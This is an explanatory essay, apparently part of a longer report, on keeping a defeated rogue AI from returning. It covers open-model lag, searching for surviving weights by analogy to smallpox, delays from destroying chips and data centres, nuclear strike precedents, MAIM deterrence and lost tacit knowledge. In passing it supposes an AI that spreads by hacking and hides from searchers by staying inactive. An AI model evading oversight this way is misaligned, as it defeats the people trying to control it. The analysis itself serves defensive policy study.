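The real gap between open and closed models may be larger than Epoch estimates. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once it is plausibly as good as the older closed one. If the open model must score higher, the gap grows to six months. Epoch also points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't tune them for, and that companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Applying that to Epoch's lower figure would give nearly eight months, but this is only a rough guide because the two analyses use different sets of tests.

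For a rogue AI that spreads by breaking into computers, skill at hacking may matter more than a general score. AISI found in 2026 that the best open models were about four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The short tasks are stronger evidence because AISI has many of them and only a few simulated networks.

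CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put open models six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

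All of these estimates are in months rather than years. If governments erased every closed model but left the downloaded ones alone, the best remaining AI would be about as capable as the best closed AI was four to eight months earlier. If the rogue AI had existed for half a year before its defeat, some of the surviving models might already be as capable as it was.

The gap measures how long open developers took to catch up while they had plenty of chips, money and staff, and often closed models to learn from, so it doesn't predict when another dangerous AI will appear. After a war that destroyed most data centres, the last four months of progress might take ten years to repeat, because nobody could train a better model until they had replaced the chips. The gap also measures only ability, not intent. People use today's open models every day without losing control of them, and a model slightly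 weaker than the rogue AI might be manageable.

Still, people who had such files would not have to start again. They could adapt a surviving model for a new purpose with far less computing power than it took to train. They could also use it to write code and design experiments for a successor, or train a new model on its output, which might pass on some of its traits. The surviving models could also do harm themselves. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

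Destroying the large data centres would not necessarily stop people from running these models either. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. To undo more than about a year of progress, governments would therefore have to seize or disable gaming computers in private homes, which would be hard to justify once the visible danger is over.

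### Proving that something is gone

If people search for surviving copies of the AI and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a copy if one existed. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that a copy survives. If the search would have found it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If the search would have found it only one time in five, the chance is still about 44%. Repeating a poor search doesn't help much if it keeps missing the same hiding places.

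The best-known successful search of this kind was for smallpox. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. Before declaring victory, the World Health Organization (WHO) required at least two years of active searching after a country's last known case. Health workers went from village to village showing people pictures of the rash, laboratories tested samples from suspicious cases, and the WHO offered a $1,000 reward for reporting a real one. Independent commissions then checked the work. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's member states accepted its conclusion in May 1980.

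Two years without a detected case was strong evidence that smallpox was gone. The virus has no animal host, and nearly everyone who could pass it on had an obvious rash. To survive, it had to infect somebody new every two or three weeks, so a chain of infection hidden for two years would have needed about forty cases in a row. Even if health workers had only a 10% chance of noticing each case, the chance of missing all forty would be about 1.5%.

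But the commission certified only that people had stopped catching smallpox, not that the virus no longer existed. In August 1978, before the certification and ten months after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham in England. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that was studying the virus, and she died a month later. Her mother caught it from her and recovered. Investigators never settled how the virus had reached Parker.

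After Parker's death, the WHO pressed laboratories harder to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In the 1990s governments agreed in principle to destroy those too, but they have kept postponing doing so, partly because some scientists want the virus for work on vaccines and drugs.

The victors over a rogue AI would face the same temptation. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to capture versions of the AI and study them. They had good reason, because a captured copy might show what had gone wrong in its training, which the developers of the next system would badly need to know. Whether keeping a copy is worth the risk depends a lot on what else has survived. One well-guarded copy adds little danger if thousands of people already have models nearly as capable. But if every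 other copy is gone, the captured one becomes the easiest way for the AI to return, and the case for destroying it is much stronger.

Official collections of smallpox are known, but other samples can be forgotten. In July 2014, workers clearing out a cold-storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that at least two still contained live virus. The world had accepted 34 years earlier that the disease was gone, and the US believed all its samples were in one secure laboratory. Even destroying the last sample of a virus may not be final. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had re-created horsepox, a related virus that many scientists thought was extinct.

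Stored weights are more like the forgotten smallpox vials than like the disease. Smallpox outbreaks were detectable because people got sick, and outside a freezer the virus could not survive without making more people sick. A stored model causes nothing comparable, so twenty years without incident would be excellent evidence that nobody is catching smallpox but almost no evidence about whether a drive in a safe holds a copy of the AI. A running AI differs from smallpox too, because it might notice that people were looking for it and stay inactive, which a virus can't do.

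Some of the differences make the AI less likely to return than smallpox. If a vial of smallpox breaks, the virus can infect whoever is nearby, while an AI's file does nothing until somebody runs it on a suitable computer. A drive that nobody looks after may also become unreadable within a few decades. But a file that somebody does look after can last indefinitely, because every copy is as good as the original. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a country could hand over its drives in front of inspectors and keep duplicates.

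People could probably never certify that no copy of the AI exists. They might be able to certify the narrower claim that nobody is running a very large model, because such a model needs large concentrations of chips and electricity that inspectors could watch. The smallpox commission could finish its work because the disease could return only through a laboratory. AI inspectors would have to keep working for as long as the files might be readable and suitable chips existed, and they would have to look for smaller and smaller machines as chips and methods improved.

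## How long destroying hardware delays a successor

Even if searchers found every copy of the defeated AI, people could still train a new one. Destroying the machines they would need is the most direct way to delay them. Nobody has tried this on AI, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which, like AI projects, need equipment few suppliers make, people with rare skills, and material that takes years to accumulate.

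### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Much of the world condemned the raid at first. But Jeffrey Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel claimed to have set Iraq's nuclear program back by at least a decade, and that many Western officials came to see it as a success.

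Iraqi evidence that emerged later makes the attack look less successful. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used several new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme, and found that the attack left Iraq with a harder and slower technical route to a bomb. But it also found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

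The reactor's purpose helps explain both effects. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, Braut-Hegghammer explained that Iraq intended to use Osirak to learn skills, not to make plutonium for weapons. It would need those skills if it later acquired a more suitable reactor beyond inspectors' reach. Until the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb was vague and badly organised. Afterwards, according to Fields, Saddam Hussein formally set up a secret programme and oversaw it himself. His scientists tried several ways of enriching uranium at once, at great expense, while Iraq was at war with Iran.

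Some American officials suspected this might happen. Ten weeks after the raid, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have made it keener to acquire nuclear weapons (The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, 2021).

Iraq never got a bomb, but the raid was only part of the reason. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and after it lost the war that followed, UN inspectors found and dismantled its secret programme. Fields thinks that without the invasion Iraq could well have been able to build a weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s. Nobody can say when Iraq would have built one if Osirak had been left intact, because before the raid it had no weapons programme, and so no schedule to delay.

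The second Israeli strike looks more successful. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern Syrian province of Deir el-Zour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as a reactor that North Korea is believed to have built. Syria levelled the site and never fully answered questions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. However, it had relied on a foreign builder, a civil war broke out four years later, and the government fell in 2024, so it is hard to tell how much the strike contributed to the apparent lack of further attempts.

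After the strike, outsiders still did not know what else Syria had. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that inspectors took samples in 2024 from three places connected to the destroyed reactor and found uranium that had come from human activity. In September 2026, nineteen years after the bombing, the IAEA was still working out which materials and buildings Syria had failed to declare, according to a confidential IAEA report described in Julia Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026).

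### Sixteen attacks compared

Two cases are too few to generalise from, so Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were.

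The peacetime result rests on only two cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) noted in a later article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, that the only peacetime strikes since 1941 were those on Iraq and Syria. Their explanation of why those strikes worked may be more useful than the average result. Each country had concentrated its facilities in one place, so a single raid could destroy most of what mattered. Iraq also depended on a foreign supplier, and France refused to help its nuclear programme after the raid. In 1991, the United States and its allies bombed Iraq for weeks but had limited success against its nuclear plants, because they did not know which plants existed or where they were.

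Fuhrmann and Kreps expected a strike on Iran to achieve less because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the trained people to rebuild fairly quickly without foreign help.

Their study also found that the attacks that delayed a bomb came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support. Governments considering an attack on an AI project could face the same problem. An early strike would do the most good but would be hard to justify when the project had not yet done anything dangerous.

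### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities during a twelve-day war. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the attack, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could produce a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they raised this estimate to between nine months and a year, as The Straits Times reported in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, and after two months the estimate had not changed.

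The attacks therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, according to the intelligence agencies' figures. The estimated year starts when Iran decides to build one, so it does not get shorter while Iran does nothing.

Destroying three industrial plants caused a delay of only six months, and the main reason seems to be that the bombs did not reach Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had already enriched about 440 kg to 60% purity, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The IAEA thinks this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the material was probably in deep underground sites that American bombs could not penetrate. This stockpile is the nearest nuclear equivalent to an AI's stored weights, because it is the product of years of work by machines that no longer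 exist and takes up much less space than they did.

Iran does not appear to have rebuilt anything at its bombed nuclear sites. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or reconstruct them since June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). Earlier that year, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment capability, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The delay at those sites had reached seventeen months by November 2026 and is continuing.

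But the inspectors can see much less than they could before the attacks. They have visited Iran only once since the 2025 war, in September 2026, to check a power station at Bushehr, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency has never inspected it. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Satellites can show that nobody is rebuilding a known site, but that is weak evidence about what is happening at an unknown one.

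Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November 2026 that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended, according to CBS News' *Iranian official rules out U.N. inspections of damaged nuclear sites*. Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief said Iran had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, as The Times of Israel reported in *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but burying a plant is a sensible response to a threat of bombing, whatever the plant's purpose.

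### Delay and motive

Bombing a programme changes how long rebuilding takes, and it can also change how much people want to rebuild. A long delay does not help much if the bombing also makes people much more determined to try again.

Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of starting a serious weapons programme, and that such a programme takes five years. On average, the country starts after 20 years and finishes after 25. Now suppose an attack doubles the work to ten years but raises the yearly chance of starting to 20%. The country then starts after five years on average and finishes after 15, ten years sooner than it would have without the attack. These numbers are invented, but Braut-Hegghammer thinks roughly this may have happened in Iraq.

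She suggests that the outcome depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that starting again would cost too much, and may struggle to find suppliers. A country halfway there might give up or rebuild. One that already has the whole technology can rebuild quickly, has officials and scientists with a stake in continuing, and may conclude that only a bomb will prevent another attack. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to treat it as much more.

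Iran was in the most advanced group, and it is too early to know what it will decide. In an analysis summarised by Iran International, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute argues that the 2025 strikes could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb, but that they could also make it more attractive to keep the option open without building one, because Iran has learned how exposed it is. By September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing.

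The motive to rebuild AI would depend a lot on who destroyed the hardware. If a rival bombed a country's data centres to stop it getting ahead, that country would be in Iraq's position and might want AI even more. But few people would want to start again right away if people everywhere had wrecked their own machines to defeat an AI that was killing them. In that case, the lost hardware would matter mainly because it would limit how fast they could rebuild if they or their children changed their minds.

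### Replacing the chips

AI developers train large models on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100. Several steps in making these chips depend on one or a few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on the chips, and a single German supplier, Zeiss, makes the mirrors for those machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses the machines to make nearly all of the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of the fast memory that goes with the chips.

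Saboteurs have exploited a bottleneck like this before. In 1942 and 1943 the Allies and the Norwegian resistance attacked a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, because it was Germany's only source of the heavy water that German scientists wanted for a reactor. Chipmaking has several such bottlenecks, so a fairly small number of strikes could stop most production of the best AI chips. How long the stoppage lasted would depend on which step of production the attackers hit.

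Destroying only the data centres would cause the shortest delay. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's total AI computing power had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so about 70% of the total is less than a year old. If the chip factories survived and kept up the past year's pace, they could replace everything in about a year and a half. Preparing buildings for the new chips need not take longer than making them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in a former factory in Memphis in about four months.

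Destroying the chip factories would add several years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020, began building it in 2021 and started full production there in late 2024. It can build faster in Taiwan, where experienced contractors are nearby, but even there two years is quick. For these projects, TSMC was also already operating, so it could send trained staff and order from working equipment suppliers.

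Losing ASML and its machines would delay a successor for longer. ASML shipped its first extreme ultraviolet test machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. A second attempt should be quicker because engineers would know that the technology works, though how much quicker depends on which of them survive and what they remember.

Even that loss would not end AI, because older machines can make fairly good chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, without extreme ultraviolet light. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, also makes AI chips without ASML's best machines, at a higher cost and with more defects. To set AI back to below its 2023 level, attackers would therefore have to destroy a much larger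 and more scattered part of the chip industry.

They would also have to deal with existing chips, which can last for years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory over 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate, and half within about seven years. Many of the faults were probably less serious. But failures may become more common as chips age, and spare parts would be scarce after a war. A chip stored unused in a dry warehouse should wear out much more slowly than one in constant use.

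The delay depends heavily on how many chips survive. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI computing power in early 2026 was equal to more than 15 million H100s. Destroying 99.99% of that would still leave the equivalent of about 1,500.

A general collapse would leave much less to rebuild with than a targeted strike. After a strike on data centres and chip factories, the power stations, chemical plants, universities and banks would still be there, and governments could spend enormous sums replacing what they had lost. After a collapse, chipmakers would also lack steady electricity, very pure water and gases, and thousands of specialised parts, and efforts to supply these would compete with the need for food. The delay would then depend on how fast the whole economy recovered, which could take the centuries that Rodriguez estimated. But using leftover chips is much easier than making new ones.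 A thousand H100s need a little over a megawatt, which a small hydroelectric station can supply.

### When a successor gets easier to train

A rebuilder can replace the lost hardware or, with a small collection of chips, wait for better training methods. As researchers find these, a given ability takes less computing power to train.

Suppose the defeated AI took C FLOP to train, and the best-equipped rebuilder can muster only U. Suppose also that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years, matching the old system takes C/gᵗ. The rebuilder can do it once that has fallen to U, so C/gᵗ = U, and taking logarithms gives

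t = ln(C/U) / ln(g).

Suppose training the successor requires C = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, and the rebuilder has U = 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s can perform in a month at 40% of their top speed. The rebuilder then has 1/500 of the compute required. The delay is 5.7 years if the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, 3.5 years if it falls by a factor of six, and 2.2 years if it falls by a factor of sixteen.

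| What the rebuilder can muster for a month | g = 1.1 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chips (10²² FLOP) | 114 years | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 chips (10²⁴ FLOP) | 65 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 10,000 chips (10²⁵ FLOP) | 41 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100,000 chips (10²⁶ FLOP) | 17 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

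Destroying more chips adds little delay when research is moving fast. If research advances three-fold a year (g = 3), leaving the rebuilder with 10 chips instead of 1,000 adds only about four years, and would probably require searching many more buildings. Slowing research from three-fold to 1.1-fold a year multiplies the delay by more than eleven, however many chips are left.

Several of the formula's simplifying assumptions make it overstate the delay. It keeps U fixed, but rebuilders would be collecting and making chips in the meantime. If U grows h-fold a year, the denominator becomes ln(g) + ln(h). With g at 3 and the rebuilder's chips doubling every year, the delay falls from 5.7 years to 3.5. The rebuilder could also train for longer. A thousand chips do twelve times as much work in a year as in a month, so with g at 3 and U fixed, the rebuilder could start after 3.4 years and finish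 after 4.4. The delay also runs from when the old AI was trained, so if that was a year before its defeat, one year of the delay has passed by then.

Other assumptions make the delay look shorter. The formula leaves out the data, skilled people and computing power for experiments that rebuilders would also need, and a war might have deprived them of all of these. It also assumes that g stays steady, though g is the least certain number in it.

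### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) provides a widely used estimate. It uses Epoch AI's data on more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computing power it took to predict text equally well in different years. The requirement halved about every eight months (with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which makes g about 2.8. With 1,000 chips left, that interval gives a delay of 3.7 to 10.5 years.

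*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI published in December 2025, takes another approach. Predicting text well is not quite the same as being able to do useful things, so the paper uses a combined benchmark score, like the one in Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, and estimates how much less computing power newer models needed to reach the same score. Its estimates are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The column for g = 6 allows for faster progress of this kind.

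The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, argued for much higher rates. He suggested that the computing power needed to match an ability some leading model already has might fall 16-fold or even 60-fold a year, a trend he called catch-up progress. At 60-fold, a rebuilder with 1,000 chips would need only a year and a half.

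The higher figures are relevant because they measure catching up, which is what a rebuilder would be doing. But they come from a period when developers could cheaply train small models on the output of larger ones, and rebuilders could do the same only if some larger models had survived. Tuning for public tests can also make a small new model look closer in ability to a large old one than it is.

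A third result points the other way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models performed. Together with other improvements reported in the literature, these accounted for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That gain grew with computing power, so large projects benefited much more than small ones.

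This matters because a rebuilder after a war would be a small project by today's standards. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the delay would be about 15 years instead of 5.7. The experiments used models far smaller than 1,000 H100s could train, so such a rebuilder would probably gain more than 1.5-fold a year. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to apply a rate measured among the richest AI companies to people working with salvaged chips.

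All of these estimates also describe years in which thousands of researchers were looking for better methods, with more computing power each year. The requirement falls because of this research. If research stopped completely, g would drop to 1 and ln(g) to zero, and the delay would never end unless someone acquired more chips. In practice, g would drift towards 1 over some years, because developers could still apply published ideas that they had not yet used. Destroying chips also slows research, since researchers have to test most new methods in experiments, so a strike may lower g as well as U.

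Stopping work on methods isn't enough if chips keep improving for other purposes. If g is exactly 1 but the computing power a rebuilder can afford grows by 30% a year, the gap of 500 closes in about 24 years. A very long delay requires limits on both methods and chips, and those limits are harder to keep in force than to impose.

### Threatening to destroy AI projects

Some people want to use the threat of destruction before any AI gets out of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang.

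The argument is that if one country raced ahead to build an AI far more capable than people, it might gain power over every other country, or lose control of the AI and endanger them all. Either way, its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it. They could begin with spying and secret sabotage of the training run, go on to open cyberattacks on power supplies or data centres, and finally bomb the buildings. A country that expected this would have less reason to race. Hendrycks and his colleagues think that something like this stalemate already exists, and that governments should make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

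The proposal has one advantage over bombing as a way to prevent a successor. It mainly aims to change what governments choose to do, so if it works, nobody needs to destroy anything. It could also apply after a victory over a rogue AI, when a credible threat to wreck any new project would make secret rebuilding less attractive and might calm the kind of race that Schelling feared.

The main objection to sabotage is that it only delays a successor. A country that loses a data centre still has its engineers, its methods and probably a backup of its weights, so it can resume once it finds more chips. If the chip factories are intact, that may take a year or two. The experience with Iran suggests that countries under threat also learn to bury and scatter what they value, and that an attack can end inspections that outsiders relied on. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely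 to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported in July that American analysts did not expect the strikes then under way to soften Iran's terms.

A defender of MAIM can fairly reply that a threat can deter without causing permanent damage, since a company that expects to lose its data centre every two years has little reason to build one. But rivals would have to be able to repeat the attack for decades, be willing to risk a war each time, and see each project coming. Projects get harder to detect as training methods improve. If the methods become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years about 1,000 chips could complete a month-long training run that takes 100,000 today, and that many would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

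## Whether the knowledge of how to build AI can be lost

Engineers whose data centres have been destroyed still know how to train a model, and as long as they or their students do, a shortage of chips only slows them down. If that knowledge were lost, people might be unable to build a successor for a long time, even with plenty of chips. Schell thought that knowledge of this kind could never be erased, but two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh thought some of it could.

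*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) begins by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words, equations or diagrams, and so can copy and store. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could, such as how to ride a bicycle. Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies is safe short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, and it is lost if the last people who have it die without training anyone.

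If designing a nuclear weapon takes a lot of tacit knowledge, a long enough pause in the work would destroy part of the ability to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that about two generations would be long enough. The weapons would then have been "uninvented" in a limited sense. The textbooks would still exist and a country could build weapons again, but it would have to reinvent much of the craft instead of copying it.

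The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories to find out how much of the work depended on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted their article in *Knowing Machines*. The designers had huge computer programs and some of the world's fastest machines, but they insisted that the programs were approximations and that a designer needed experience to know when to trust them. One had tried to put what he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, few enough for the skill to disappear within a working lifetime.

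The designers had a reason to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and if good judgement comes only from testing, a ban would destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered. So did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to argue that their programs were enough.

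### Copying the bomb

Later weapons programmes can be used to check what the designers said. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the bomb took slightly longer than making the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

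British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid most of the work. In 1944, planners had expected a postwar atomic research centre to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The dates below are MacKenzie's and are approximate.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
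|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known contact with experienced designers |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, little on design |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |

These times are weaker evidence than they look. Each country also had to make the nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they can't separate the two. Every country in the table also seems to have succeeded at its first test, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did fail in its first two tests in 1953, even though its staff could read Los Alamos's documents,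 but it had deliberately tried something new. Having a description of a working bomb seems to have kept later programmes from failing, but not to have saved them much time.

The original project is perhaps the clearest case of people underestimating the practical work. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because the job there would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

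MacKenzie and Spinardi note three limits to their argument. Anyone rebuilding the atomic bomb would know that it can be done, which nobody knew for certain in 1942. They could find some of the necessary skills in other industries, such as civil nuclear power. And they might settle for a much cruder weapon than any government has wanted so far. All three limits apply to AI, probably with more force.

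### Beginners and a forgotten material

In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory ran a secret study called the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether one more country, the "Nth", could design a nuclear bomb without help. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and let them use only unclassified information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

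The experiment is good evidence that a bomb design is hard to keep secret, but much weaker evidence that a society that had lost its engineers could build a bomb. The three men had never worked with an experienced designer, which seems to refute the idea of uninvention, but they didn't build anything. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. That spared them the practical work that had taken up so much of the Soviet and British effort. They had also trained as physicists in working universities, where plenty of people could teach them the ordinary skills of their field.

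The United States forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. A government plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989, then shut down the production line. About a decade later, the United States needed more of it to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Making Fogbank again added about $69 million to the refurbishment and delayed it by about a year.

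Following the old instructions wasn't enough. Los Alamos later explained that a modern ingredient was purer than the original, and that an impurity in the original had been essential. The original workers hadn't known this, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out. In a paper on disarmament quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Ford warned that a skill of this sort can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence.

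The Americans did make Fogbank again. They had money, a working chemical industry, some of the old records, and old samples to compare with the new ones. They lost the skill for roughly a decade, and might never have recovered it if nobody had wanted more Fogbank.

The designers' skill hasn't disappeared either. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and for a while it seemed that the generation trained on tests might retire without successors. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the government instead paid for giant lasers, other experimental machines and supercomputers, which the laboratories used to recruit and train a new generation. *Repairing Credibility* (2012), by Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, describes how the laboratories rebuilt trust in their expertise around simulations and smaller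 experiments after full tests ended. This revises the 1995 account, in which knowledge is lost when people stop the practice that produced it. An institution with enough money can change what its experts need to know and how they learn it, so pausing one practice is unlikely to eliminate expertise that somebody still wants.

### Losing people and losing buildings

Disasters usually destroy both people and equipment, so it is hard to compare the effects of losing each. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examines a case in which the two effects could be measured separately. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and later from Austrian ones. During the Second World War, Allied bombers wrecked many university buildings. The dismissals and the bombing each hit some departments hard and left others untouched. Neither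 had much to do with how promising a department's research was, so Waldinger could treat them as two natural experiments and compare what the departments published afterwards.

Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, where a standard deviation measures how much output typically varied. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but the damage from the dismissals was still visible almost fifty years later. Losing the most distinguished scientists did particular harm, and departments that had lost good people went on to hire weaker ones.

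This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. A department could replace its laboratory benches and still had its journals, but it couldn't easily replace a group of people who knew how to do good research and recognise it in others.

The German case is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a technology everywhere. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working, so American or British chemistry gained from Germany's loss. Some of them helped to build the atomic bomb. If one country bans AI and its researchers move abroad, its own AI industry may suffer for decades without the world losing any of their knowledge. Buildings and equipment would also matter more for AI than they did for most science in the 1930s. Mathematicians needed little more than a desk, and even chemists needed far less than a modern AI team, which can't test its ideas without a lot of chips.

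### What would have to come apart

A technology depends on more than people and equipment. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear arsenal as a system that must be continually paid for, staffed and defended, and asks what would have to break down before a country could no longer easily rebuild it. He takes three elements (materials, skills and meanings) from earlier research on how technologies disappear, and adds a fourth, institutions. "Meanings" covers what people think the technology is for and whether they consider it legitimate.

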